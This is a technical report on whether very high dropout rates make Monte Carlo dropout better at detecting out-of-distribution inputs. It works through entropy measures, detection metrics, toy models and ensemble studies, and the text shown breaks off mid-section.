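# High dropout rates and out-of-distribution detection: does making predictions fragile help, and what does it cost in accuracy?

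## What are dropout, repeated dropout passes and out-of-distribution detection?

Dropout is a method of training neural networks that switches off a random selection of the network's units at every training step. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) introduced it to reduce overfitting, which happens when a large network fits its training examples closely but does much worse on new ones. Practitioners usually turn dropout off once training ends. If they leave it on, the network can give a different answer to the same input on each pass, and how much the answers vary gives some indication of how far to trust them.

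Dropout could therefore be used for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than the training data. One proposal deliberately sets the dropout rate, the probability p that a unit is off in a given pass, very high, in the hope that predictions will stay stable across passes on familiar inputs but vary on unfamiliar ones.

### A classifier's output

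A network that sorts images into K classes ends in K raw numbers, $z_1, \ldots, z_K$, one per class. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax converts raw outputs of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The predicted class is the one with the largest probability, which is usually called the model's confidence.

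Softmax has no entry for "none of these". If the classes are cat, dog and horse, it assigns all the probability to those three even for a photograph of a teapot, and the split need not be even. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, warned against reading the softmax output as the model's confidence. In their two-class example, a point far from all training data gets class 1 with probability 1 because the fitted function extrapolates.

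### Dropout during training

Take a hidden layer whose units have the values (activations) $h_1, h_2, \ldots$ for some training example. Dropout draws a mask, a random pattern of kept and dropped units, and replaces each activation as follows. The formula is the one in the online textbook chapter *Dropout*:

$$h' = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } p \\ \dfrac{h}{1-p} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

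Suppose the activations are 2, 1, 4 and 3, the dropout rate p is 0.5, and the mask keeps the first and third units. The next layer then receives 4, 0, 8 and 0. Dividing by 1−p preserves each activation's expected value, so later layers receive inputs of about the usual size. But the noise around that expected value grows quickly with the rate. The random multiplier has variance p/(1−p), which is 1 at a rate of 0.5 and 9 at a rate of 0.9, where each surviving activation is multiplied by 10.

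Each training example gets a new mask, so a unit can't depend on any particular other unit to correct its errors. Hinton and colleagues attributed dropout's benefit to this, because it breaks up groups of units that only work together.

At prediction time, the usual practice is to keep every unit and draw no mask, and with the rescaling above, nothing else needs to change. The 2012 version used a dropout rate of 0.5, did not rescale the remaining activations during training, and halved the outgoing weights afterwards. In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) treat the two schemes as equivalent if the learning rate and initial weights are set to suit the scheme.

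### Many sub-networks, one set of weights

Each mask leaves a smaller network active. A network with n droppable units contains $2^n$ such sub-networks, which all share the same weights. Srivastava and colleagues describe dropout as training this whole collection, with each sub-network getting "trained very rarely, if at all".

Dropout resembles bagging, which trains several models on resampled versions of the data and averages their predictions. Goodfellow, Warde-Farley and colleagues (2013) point out in *Maxout Networks* that the resemblance holds best when each training update is large enough to make the sub-network selected by the current mask fit the current example. Warde-Farley, Goodfellow and colleagues (2013) add in *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks* that the vast majority of sub-networks never receive an update of their own, so anything they can do comes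 from updates made while training other sub-networks.

Warde-Farley and colleagues also tested how well a single pass without dropout approximates the average over all sub-networks. They used networks with two hidden layers of ten units, which have $2^{20}$ masks (about a million), few enough to run them all. On seven two-class tasks, with 50 trained networks per task, test error did not differ significantly between the single pass and the exact geometric mean over all sub-networks. The arithmetic mean gave test errors within 0.75 percentage points of the geometric mean. These tests measured accuracy on familiar data at a dropout rate of 0.5, where every mask is equally likely. They don't show what happens at a rate of 0.9, where a layer of 1,000 units keeps only about 100 on an average pass.

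In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers trained 360 separate networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, giving each network its own weights and one fixed dropout mask. The averaged predictions of the 360 networks had an error rate of 1.66%, against 1.06% for the best single network trained with ordinary dropout. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison somewhat favours dropout, because they had tuned the training settings for it. Still, the result suggests that much of dropout's benefit comes from sharing weights between sub-networks. This sharing also means that dropout passes are far from independent, and the sub-networks may well make some of the same mistakes.

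### Monte Carlo dropout

Gal and Ghahramani gave the name Monte Carlo (MC) dropout to the practice of leaving dropout on at prediction time and averaging several passes. They justified it as an approximation to Bayesian inference, which weighs many possible settings of the weights instead of committing to one. The procedure itself is short:

1. Train the network with dropout as usual.
2. For a new input x, draw a mask and run the network, which gives a softmax output $p_1$.
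3. Draw a fresh mask and run the same input again, until there are T outputs $p_1, \ldots, p_T$.
4. Average them class by class: $\bar p = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t$.

The average of the T outputs is the prediction, and their spread around it is the measure of uncertainty. Here, a prediction is fragile if it changes when a new dropout mask is applied.

Gal and Ghahramani tried this on a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, with a dropout rate of 0.5 just before the last layer. They rotated an image of the digit 1 in steps to make 12 images, and ran each one through the network 100 times. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5, and the last five as 7. For images in the middle of the sequence, the softmax values for a class varied over almost the whole range from 0 to 1. A single pass could still return a value near 1, which would have given a user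 no warning of this spread.

Dropout came only before the last layer, so the earlier layers computed the same features on all 100 passes, and all the scatter came from the final step. Two experiments with the same dropout rate p can therefore differ a lot in how much of the network they disturb, depending on where the dropout layers are.

How many passes to run depends on the purpose. In a regression example, Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 for a smooth plot but found 10 enough for a reasonable estimate. On MNIST, Srivastava and colleagues had to average about 50 sampled networks to match the accuracy of one pass without dropout. Averaging more gave slightly better accuracy, but the difference was well within the noise. On familiar data, then, extra passes add little accuracy, and the reason to run them is to measure the spread of the predictions. *Galaxy Morphology Classification* (2026),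 a recent application to astronomical images, notes that computation grows linearly with the number of passes and that the network's architecture doesn't have to change. The passes can also run in parallel.

### Two ways to get a flat average

The entropy of a softmax output q is $H[q] = -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k$. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when all K classes have equal shares. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged output $\bar p$. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, estimate its two components from dropout passes, and their formula rearranges to:

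$$\underbrace{H[\bar p]}_{\text{predictive entropy}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H[p_t]}_{\text{average entropy of single passes}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

Mutual information is the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the single passes. It comes entirely from disagreement between the passes, so it is zero if they all return the same output.

Consider two inputs to a three-class network, with three passes each. Both average out to exactly one third per class.

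| | Confident passes that disagree | Unsure passes that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Pass 1 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Pass 2 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Pass 3 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Average | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Predictive entropy | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Average entropy of single passes | 0.11 | 1.10 |
| Mutual information | 0.99 | 0 |

(Entries of 0.33 are exact thirds.) The averaged output is the same for these inputs, but mutual information separates them completely.

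Researchers usually interpret the average entropy of single passes as a measure of ambiguity in the data (aleatoric uncertainty), and mutual information as a measure of uncertainty about the right weights (epistemic uncertainty). Smith and Gal's example of ambiguity is a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7. It lies close to the training data but still gets high predictive entropy, so a detector that relies on predictive entropy will wrongly flag it as out-of-distribution. According to *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019), a collection of models should give a nearly uniform average prediction on unfamiliar inputs, while the individual predictions may each have much lower entropy. The left-hand column of the table describes this pattern, which the high-dropout proposal is also meant to produce.

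With $T$ passes, the estimated mutual information can't exceed $\ln T$. If ten passes each put nearly all their probability on one class, they can cover at most ten classes, so on a 1,000-class problem their average stays far from uniform even if every pass picks a different class.

*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites work showing that mutual information does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance, and that existing estimators perform almost at random once the data contain a non-trivial amount of real ambiguity. The paper's preferred alternative is the variance of each class probability across passes. Smith and Gal had found that the two quantities are closely related, since the variance is the leading term in a series expansion of the mutual information. In the table, the variance averaged over classes is about 0.21 on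 the left and 0 on the right.

### Scoring, thresholds and kinds of unfamiliar input

An OOD detector gives each input a score that should be higher the more unusual the input is, and flags inputs that score above a threshold. The simplest score is one minus the softmax confidence. *Out of Distribution Data Detection Using Dropout Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) computes three candidate scores from the same set of dropout passes: predictive entropy, mutual information and the largest entry of the averaged output.

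One can choose the threshold using only familiar data. Sjögren and Trygg (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks Using Distance to Modelled Embedding*, compare a new input's score with the scores of a validation set of familiar examples kept out of training. A threshold at the 95th percentile of those scores flags about 5% of familiar inputs, but the share of unfamiliar inputs it flags has to be measured.

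An input can be unfamiliar in different ways, and dropout experiments don't all test the same one. For example, a network might be trained on the digits 0 to 4.

- **An unseen class.** Someone feeds it a 7, or a letter, or a photograph of a shoe. No answer the network can give is correct, so flagging the input is always right. A shoe is presumably easier to flag than a 7, which shares its pen strokes with the training digits.
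- **A corrupted image of a known class.** The input is a 3 under heavy blur or noise. A correct answer exists and the network may well find it, in which case a flag throws away a good prediction.
- **The network's own mistakes.** The input is an ordinary 3 from the same source as the training data, and the network calls it a 2. This task usually goes by the name of misclassification detection, and it involves no OOD input at all.

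Dropout rates are hard to compare using misclassification detection, because the task is to separate the network's right answers from its wrong ones, and changing the rate changes which answers are wrong. A less accurate network may make many additional errors that are easy to flag, and so score better at detecting its own mistakes while classifying less well. When the task is to detect an unseen class, the two groups are inputs from known classes and inputs from the unseen class, which don't depend on the network's answers.

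Smith and Gal study adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause a confident wrong answer. The attack tends to lower entropy, so results on these inputs don't apply directly to shoes or blurred digits.

### AUROC and FPR95

Researchers mostly compare detectors with two summary figures. The first, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random in-distribution one, with ties counting as half. Suppose four in-distribution inputs have scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and four OOD inputs have scores of 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. The OOD input scores higher in 13 of the 16 possible pairs (2 + 3 + 4 + 4), so the AUROC is 13/16, or about 0.81. Chance level is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1.

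FPR95 is the false positive rate at one particular threshold. If a test uses 100 familiar and 100 unfamiliar images, the threshold is set so that 95 of the familiar ones pass. If 40 of the unfamiliar ones also pass, the FPR95 is 40%. A lower figure is better. Some papers instead set the threshold to catch 95 of the unfamiliar images and report the percentage of familiar ones flagged by mistake, which might be 55% on the same scores. Readers need to know which group the 95% refers to in order to interpret an FPR95 figure.

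AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores. If a higher dropout rate raises the entropy of the prediction for every input but leaves the ranking of the inputs the same, neither measure changes. Flatter predictions on unfamiliar inputs therefore do not by themselves show that detection has improved, because predictions on familiar inputs may have flattened just as much.

### What p stands for

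In this report, p is the dropout rate, the probability that a unit is off. Srivastava and colleagues use p for the probability of keeping a unit, so their p = 0.1 is a dropout rate of 0.9. Their typical range of 0.5 to 0.8 for hidden units means dropout rates of 0.2 to 0.5. Confusing the two definitions can reverse the conclusion of an experiment on high dropout, because a high dropout rate would be read as a low one.

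Some papers mix the conventions for keep and dropout probabilities. In Gal and Ghahramani's formulas, p is the probability of keeping a unit, but the "dropout probability" of 0.1 or 0.2 in their experiments is the probability of dropping one. The p = 0.75 in their MNIST experiment is a learning-rate schedule parameter unrelated to dropout. Sjögren and Trygg call their p the dropout probability, but in their equation it is the probability that the multiplier equals 1, which makes it a keep probability.

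In work on pruning and sparse activations, p can also denote sparsity, the share of weights or activations that a fixed rule sets to zero, for instance the smallest 90%. Unlike a dropout rate of 0.9, a sparsity of 0.9 involves no random mask, so repeated passes on the same input give identical outputs and there is no disagreement to measure.

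## Why would a very high dropout rate flatten predictions on unfamiliar inputs?

An ordinary network rarely gives a flat prediction in a single pass, even on an input unlike anything in its training data. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) attributes this to the softmax function, a smoothed version of a rule that selects a single class, because its exponentials turn small differences between raw outputs into high confidence. The very high dropout rate is therefore meant to make confident passes predict different classes, so that the average of many passes is flatter.

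Researchers don't agree on what counts as a high dropout rate. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) describes the original rate of 0.5 as large and recommends no dropout for language models that see their training data only once. The proposal here concerns rates around 0.9, where a mask removes about nine in ten units.

### The argument step by step

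1. At a high dropout rate, different masks leave sub-networks that have few units in common.
2. Training makes these sub-networks agree on familiar inputs, because the correct label of a training example is the same whichever mask is in use.
3. Nothing in training makes them agree on inputs unlike the training data.
4. On an unfamiliar input the sub-networks therefore give scattered answers, and the average of many passes approaches the uniform distribution.

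Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2022) come close to stating all of this in *Distribution Calibration for Out-of-Domain Detection with Bayesian Approximation*. They worked on dialogue systems, which have to detect when a user's request matches none of the supported intents (150 in their data). They trained four copies of a classifier on the same data from different random seeds. On one unsupported request, the four copies gave very different outputs, and the average was close to uniform. On a supported request, to block a savings account, all four chose the right intent, with probabilities of 0.77, 0.96, 0.90 and 0.84. On another supported request, however, one copy gave a probability of 0.61 to a closely related wrong intent.

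Training many copies takes a lot of computation, so Wu and colleagues replaced them with dropout passes through a single network. They trained it at a dropout rate of 0.5 and raised the rate to 0.7 for prediction. They argue that a higher rate helps because unfamiliar data are "more vulnerable to feature loss", which makes the averaged prediction more uniform. Their illustration used four copies with separate weights, so it supports the argument for separately trained networks. Extending the argument to dropout requires a further assumption, because dropout sub-networks share weights.

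Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, write that one might intuitively choose an artificially high dropout rate to ensure enough randomness for estimating uncertainty. They raise this as a question to test experimentally and don't recommend it.

### How much two masks have in common

Each mask keeps a given unit with probability 1−p, independently of every other mask. In a layer of n units, one mask keeps n(1−p) units on average, and two masks both keep n(1−p)² of them. The expected overlap, as a share of the units that one mask keeps, is therefore

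$$\frac{n(1-p)^2}{n(1-p)} = 1-p$$

On average, two random dropout masks have half of their kept units in common at a dropout rate of 0.5, and a tenth at 0.9. With 1,000 units, two masks at a rate of 0.5 keep about 500 units each and share about 250. At 0.9, they keep about 100 each and share about 10. At 0.98, they keep about 20 each, and about two-thirds of mask pairs share no units.

Depth reduces the overlap further. If dropout acts on two successive layers, a connection between them is active only when the mask keeps the units at both ends. Two masks then share (1−p)² of their active connections, which is 25% at a rate of 0.5 and 1% at 0.9.

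But sub-networks with few units in common can still compute nearly the same thing. If a layer contains thirty near-copies of every useful feature, most masks at a dropout rate of 0.9 will keep at least one copy of each, so the answers may hardly change. Training at a high rate encourages this duplication, since a feature that only one unit carries is missing from nine passes in ten. Whether different units give different answers therefore depends on how redundantly the network represents a particular input.

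Some evidence suggests that answers spread out as the dropout rate rises. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Dropout Prediction Uncertainty Estimation Using Neuron Activation Strength*, compared rates of 0.1 and 0.3 on four prediction tasks and found that the average disagreement between passes was larger at 0.3 on all four. It more than tripled for handwritten digits, but grew by only about a tenth when the network predicted film ratings as numbers. Their test inputs came from the same sources as the training data, so a higher rate increases disagreement on familiar inputs too, and for the proposal to work, disagreement must increase more on unfamiliar ones.

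### Why training would produce agreement only on familiar inputs

Ordinary dropout training never compares the network's outputs under different masks. The outputs come to agree because they are all trained to fit the same labels. *Medical prediction from missing data with max-minus negative regularized dropout* describes a variant called R-Drop that adds an explicit comparison. It runs every training input through the network twice, with different masks, and penalises the distance between the two output distributions.

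For simple models one can write the indirect effect down. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, studied generalized linear models, a family that includes logistic regression, with dropout on the input features. They showed that training with dropout amounts, on average over masks, to minimising the ordinary loss plus a penalty. For logistic regression with weights $w_j$, the penalty is approximately

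$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i}\; q_i(1-q_i)\;\cdot\;\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j x_{ij}^2\, w_j^2$$

where $x_{ij}$ is feature j of training example i and $q_i$ is the model's predicted probability for that example. The part after the dot is the variance of the raw output across masks. (The paper's own line for this variance has an extra factor of ½, which disappears in its next equation.) Training therefore does push the spread between passes down, which is what the argument needs on familiar inputs.

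The outer sum covers only the training examples, so the loss doesn't include the spread on unfamiliar inputs. A weight $w_j$ adds nothing to the penalty on examples where feature j is zero, so a feature that is rarely active can keep a large weight. An unfamiliar input that activates several of these features together could then have a much larger spread than any training example.

Since the penalty doesn't depend on labels, Wager and colleagues also computed it on unlabelled documents to estimate it better. If someone did this with a pool that contained unusual inputs, training would reduce the spread on those inputs too, and the third step of the argument would fail for them.

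The other qualification is that the approximation becomes inaccurate when the dropout noise is large, as it is at high rates (Helmbold and Long, 2014, *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout*). The approximate penalty goes to infinity as the rate approaches 1, whereas their analysis suggests that the true penalty grows only linearly with the rate. The true penalty is still an average over the training distribution, though, so the conclusion about unfamiliar inputs doesn't depend on the approximation.

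The argument has a bigger weakness between its third and fourth steps. The sub-networks may agree on a photograph of a shoe even if nothing makes them agree. They share weights, so most of them may respond to the same curve in the image and return the same digit. Even if they disagree, their answers may not spread evenly across the classes. A network trained on the digits 0 to 4 might classify a 7 as a 1 under half the masks and as a 2 under the rest. The average prediction would then be near one half for each of those two classes and near zero for the other three.

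The law of large numbers guarantees only that the average prediction converges to its expected value, which need not be uniform, so it doesn't establish Wu and colleagues' claim that the average converges to uniform. In their measurements, the averaged predictions on unfamiliar requests hardly moved any closer to uniform between 100 and 1,000 passes. By then, the median unfamiliar request had an average prediction about as spread out as an even split over 18 of the 150 intents, compared with fewer than two for the median familiar request. That gap is useful for detection, even though the average is far from uniform.

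### A one-layer model with two classes

A small model illustrates how the dropout rate affects predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Real networks differ from it in ways that matter later in the report.

Take a network whose last hidden layer has n units and which chooses between classes A and B. Unit i contributes an amount $c_i$ to the margin, meaning the raw output for A minus the raw output for B. Positive contributions favour A and negative ones favour B. Without dropout the margin is

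$$M = \sum_i c_i$$

Suppose M is positive, so that the network answers A. With dropout on, the expected margin stays at M, and the multiplier's variance of p/(1−p) carries over to each contribution:

$$\text{variance of the margin} = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i c_i^2$$

This is the same expression that appears inside the penalty of Wager and colleagues, who also note that a normal distribution can be a reasonable approximation for a sum of many such terms. A pass flips the answer to B when the noisy margin falls below zero. With Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the chance of that is

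$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\!\left(-r\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}\right), \qquad r = \frac{M}{\sqrt{\sum_i c_i^2}}$$

The quantity r measures how well the units support the answer. It is large when many units contribute similar amounts in the same direction, and small when the contributions nearly cancel or a few large ones determine the result. The dropout rate affects only the square root, which is 1 at a rate of 0.5 and one third at 0.9.

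Suppose the layer has 1,000 units, each with a contribution of size 1. On a familiar input, 600 units contribute towards A and 400 towards B. The margin is 200, the root of the sum of squares is about 31.6, and r is about 6.3. On an OOD input, the split is 520 to 480, so the margin is 40 and r is about 1.26.

The detector runs 20 passes, counts how many give a different answer from the full network, and raises an alarm when the count reaches a threshold. At each dropout rate, the threshold is the lowest that keeps false alarms on the familiar input at about 0.5% or less.

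| Dropout rate | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units kept on average | 500 | 250 | 100 | 20 |
| Flip rate, familiar input | about 0% | 0.01% | 1.8% | 18% |
| Flip rate, OOD input | 10% | 23% | 34% | 43% |
| Flips needed for an alarm | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| False alarms | about 0% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| OOD inputs detected | 89% | 99.5% | 98% | 51% |

(All entries use the normal approximation, which is roughest at 0.98, where so few units remain that the kept ones sometimes tie.)

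In this example, an intermediate dropout rate works best. At 0.5, the answer on the familiar input almost never flips, but about one OOD input in nine also gets through 20 passes without a flip. At 0.98, the OOD answers are close to a coin toss, which is the proposal's goal, but the familiar answer flips in almost one pass in five, and half the OOD inputs go undetected. A rate of 0.75 does slightly better than 0.9, partly because a detector can set its threshold only at whole numbers of flips.

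The best dropout rate depends on the width of the layer. With 100 units and the same 60-to-40 split, r drops from 6.3 to 2, and the prediction for the familiar input flips in 2.3% of passes at a rate of 0.5 and in 25% at 0.9. A rate of 0.5 on 100 units is therefore about as disruptive as 0.9 on 1,000 units, so the dropout rate is a fairly poor guide to how fragile the predictions will be unless the layer's width is also known.

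### What changes with unlimited passes

A dropout rate of 0.75 does better than 0.5 in the table because the detector is limited to 20 passes. With about 50 passes, a rate of 0.5 would detect the same 99.5% of OOD inputs, with essentially no false alarms. At a rate of 0.1, the prediction on the OOD input flips only about once in 14,000 passes, so detecting it would take a very large number of passes.

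With unlimited passes, the share of flips would equal the flip probability, which falls as r rises at any fixed dropout rate. Ranking inputs from the highest share of flips to the lowest is then the same as ranking them from the smallest r to the largest, and r doesn't depend on the dropout rate. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so in this model it is the same at dropout rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Sampling isn't necessary, because one pass without dropout gives every $c_i$ and therefore r.

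If a very high dropout rate improves detection even with many passes, the flip-counting model must be leaving out the cause. One possible cause is that training at 0.9 favours redundant features, which may raise r on familiar inputs. If the split on the familiar input widened from 600–400 to 700–300, r would double to 12.6, and detection would improve if the OOD input stayed at 520–480. But the OOD split might widen too, because duplicated edge detectors also fire more redundantly on an OOD image such as a shoe.

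*Finetuning with Very-large Dropout* (2024) gives some reason to think that features do change at such rates. It uses very high dropout to obtain richer representations than ordinary training produces, and reports higher accuracy on data from a shifted distribution. However, accuracy doesn't measure whether the network can flag those inputs as unfamiliar. The paper also describes training a deep network from scratch at these rates as "virtually impossible", so its method fine-tunes a large pretrained network.

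Nonlinear layers are another possible cause. Most networks pass each unit's input through a function that sets negative values to zero. When dropout acts before such a function, the noise no longer cancels out on average, because the function cuts off downward swings at zero but lets upward ones through. The expected margin then changes with the dropout rate by different amounts for different inputs, so their ranking can change too.

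The scoring rule can matter as well. The model counts flips, while MC dropout usually averages softmax outputs, and these depend on the size of the margin as well as on r. Under a standard approximation, the averaged probability for a two-class problem is the softmax probability at a reduced margin of

$$\frac{M}{\sqrt{1+\dfrac{\pi}{8}\cdot\dfrac{p}{1-p}\sum_i c_i^2}}$$

With no dropout, this equals M. At high rates the noise term dominates the denominator, and the ranking approaches the ranking by r. For example, a familiar input might have a margin of 4 and a sum of squares of 1, while an OOD input has a margin of 6 and a sum of squares of 9. The OOD input has the larger margin but much less consistent support from the units. Without dropout, its prediction is more confident, at 99.8% against 98.2% for the familiar input. At a rate of 0.5 the order reverses, with about 94% for the OOD input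 and 97% for the familiar one, and at 0.9 the figures are 74% and 87%. Dropout does improve the ranking here, but a rate of 0.5 is enough to do it. The order stays reversed at higher rates, and going to 0.9 only widens the gap.

Wu and colleagues compared prediction-time dropout rates from 0.3 to 0.8 on networks they had trained at 0.5. A rate of 0.7 remained the best even with 1,000 passes, so a shortage of passes probably doesn't explain its advantage, and high-rate training can't. If the difference is more than noise, it presumably comes from the nonlinear layers or from averaging softmax outputs.

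### When every pass turns flat

In the explanation so far, each pass makes a confident prediction, and the average is flatter because those predictions differ. A high dropout rate can also flatten the average by making each pass's prediction uncertain, and this happens on familiar inputs too.

The one-layer model shows how. Suppose that training takes place with dropout on, that the familiar training inputs all have an r of 6.3, and that training can rescale all the weights together. Rescaling leaves r and the flip rates alone, but it changes how confident the softmax output is. A pass that flips with high confidence costs a lot of loss, so the more often familiar inputs flip, the smaller the best scale. The loss is lowest when the stated probability of each pass matches how often such a pass is right, and under the normal approximation this gives a mean margin of

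$$\frac{2r^2(1-p)}{p}$$

On the familiar input, the mean margin falls from 8.9 at a dropout rate of 0.9 to 1.6 at 0.98 and 0.4 at 0.995. With dropout off, those margins correspond to confidences of 99.99%, 84% and 60%. At 0.995, the averaged prediction is about 59% on the familiar input and 52% on the OOD one, although the normal approximation is crude with only five units left. The OOD prediction is nearly uniform, as proposed, but so is the familiar one, and the difference of seven percentage points is hard to detect in 20 passes.

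Helmbold and Long's analysis includes the extreme case of this flattening, where every weight is zero. They studied linear classifiers with two classes, and note that the setting also describes the output layer of a deep network. A classifier with zero weights gives each class a probability of 50% on every input, so its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, and its dropout penalty is zero. If the penalty for another set of weights exceeds ln 2, the zero weights achieve a lower training objective. Their predictions are the same for every input, so they contain no information about which inputs are unfamiliar.

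They also found that a classifier relying on a single feature is an exception, because its penalty stays below ln 2 however large the weight becomes. Suppose the feature always indicates the right class, its weight is enormous, and the dropout rate is 0.9. Nine passes in ten drop the feature and return a flat 50%, and the tenth returns almost 100%. The training loss is about 0.62, lower than with zero weights, so training can keep this classifier. Yet its averaged prediction on a familiar input is only 55%.

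Small layers can produce flat passes regardless of training. In a layer of 50 units with a dropout rate of 0.98, more than a third of the masks drop every unit. On each of those passes, the network returns the same output for every input.

Predictive entropy can rise at a high dropout rate because individual passes give flat predictions or because the passes disagree with each other. Mutual information can help distinguish these causes because it falls towards zero as the individual predictions flatten.

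## Do sub-networks really disagree more on unfamiliar inputs?

The high-dropout proposal assumes that sub-networks disagree more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. The closest tests of this used separately trained networks, so their results may not fully apply to dropout.

### Why sub-networks share errors

The masks are independent random draws, but every pass uses the same trained weights. Averaging more passes reduces the randomness from the masks but doesn't correct any error in the weights.

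Even at high dropout rates, where masks overlap little, sub-networks can make the same error on an unfamiliar input if many units carry the same feature. Suppose a network that tells cats from dogs has learned to recognise dogs mostly by a coarse brown texture, and it is given a photo of a doormat. Most masks keep some of the units that respond to the texture, so most passes classify the doormat as a dog.

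All the sub-networks also come from one training run. They share the same initial weights and sequence of training examples, and an update made under one mask changes weights that many later masks will keep. Two separately trained networks start from different random weights, so one may learn to recognise dogs by texture and the other by the shape of the ears.

Researchers often describe this difference in terms of the loss surface, which gives the network's training error for every setting of its weights. Training moves downhill on this surface into a low region, called a mode. Runs with different random seeds usually end in different modes, whereas all the sub-networks of one dropout network come from a single mode.

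At very high rates it is misleading to picture them as close neighbours, though. If w stands for the outgoing weights of a layer, then applying a mask and rescaling moves them by a root-mean-square distance of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}\;\lVert w\rVert$$

This distance is a third of the length of w at a dropout rate of 0.1, equal to the length of w at 0.5, and three times the length of w at 0.9. At 0.9, sub-networks are far from the full network, so any similarity in their answers has to come from their shared training.

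### Weak and similar members

Zhang, Gao and Sabuncu (2021), in *Ex uno plures*, looked into why MC dropout does worse than a deep ensemble, a set of networks trained separately from different random starting weights. They start from a standard result about averaging, which for squared error is:

$$\text{error of the average} = \text{average error of the members} - \text{average squared distance of the members from their average}$$

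An ensemble needs members that are accurate and differ from each other. Zhang and colleagues found that dropout sub-networks were individually no better than the members of a deep ensemble, and that their predictions were much less diverse. They hypothesize that shared weights and joint training are the likely causes.

Dropout rates are usually around 0.1 to 0.2, so two masks share 80% to 90% of their kept units. Raising the rate would make the sub-networks more diverse, but Zhang and colleagues warn that it often makes the individual sub-networks much worse, which can cancel the benefit.

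Their alternative, orthogonal dropout, divides a network's weights into five non-overlapping sets and trains each as a separate sub-network. The procedure trains the weights that are still available, selects the most useful fifth of the network, fine-tunes that part alone, and repeats these steps with the remaining weights. The five sub-networks share only a final layer, which keeps its random initial weights. The table gives their accuracy on four sets of images.

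| Images | One network | MC dropout, 30 passes | Orthogonal dropout, 5 sub-networks | Deep ensemble, 5 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | 94.4% | 95.1% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.0% | 73.3% | 77.7% | 76.7% |
| CUB-200 | 50.1% | 50.2% | 61.4% | 55.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 56.3% | 56.3% | 63.2% | 61.4% |

On three of the four sets, MC dropout was at most 0.3 percentage points more accurate than a single network. It was also less well calibrated than the deep ensemble. On CIFAR-100, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 9.0 percentage points for MC dropout, 3.8 for the deep ensemble and 1.9 for orthogonal dropout.

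A sub-network with a fifth of the weights can evidently be a good classifier if it has its own training and a well-chosen mask. A dropout rate of 0.8 also keeps about a fifth of the units, but it chooses them at random, and hardly any of the resulting sub-networks receive an update of their own. We can't credit the gain to diversity alone, because Zhang and colleagues found that selecting the weights and freezing the final layer also reduced overfitting. The figures are for familiar images, so they give only indirect evidence about OOD inputs.

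### Networks from separate modes

In *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023) tested separately trained networks on OOD images. They trained five copies of an image classifier, DenseNet-121, on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The copies' accuracy on familiar images ranged from 74.25% to 74.46%.

The five copies varied much more in their ability to detect OOD images. With RankFeat, a detection score that removes the dominant component of a network's features before scoring an input, FPR95 on iNaturalist's nature photographs ranged from 46.6% to 84.7%. FPR95 is the share of OOD images accepted as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar images. Training on familiar images had evidently left the networks' responses to unfamiliar ones largely undetermined, as the high-dropout argument assumes.

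Combining four networks improved detection, lowering the average FPR95 on iNaturalist from 58.4% to 53.4% for softmax confidence and from 63.1% to 40.9% for RankFeat. But Fang and colleagues averaged the networks' raw outputs or features and applied an ordinary detection score to the result, rather than using disagreement as the score. The improvement may therefore simply come from averaging out differences between the networks.

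They also made an ensemble by adding random noise to the weights of copies of one trained network. It improved detection less than an ensemble of independent networks did, which fits the idea that members from a single mode contribute less. But the copies stayed close to the original network, whereas dropout at 0.9 produces sub-networks far from it, so the experiment is a better guide to low dropout rates than to high ones.

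### Disagreement at a fixed level of uncertainty

Even separately trained networks may not disagree in the way that the proposal needs. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested the common explanation that ensembles are more uncertain on OOD data because their members disagree more there. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction q by

$$U(q) = 1 - \sum_k q_k^2$$

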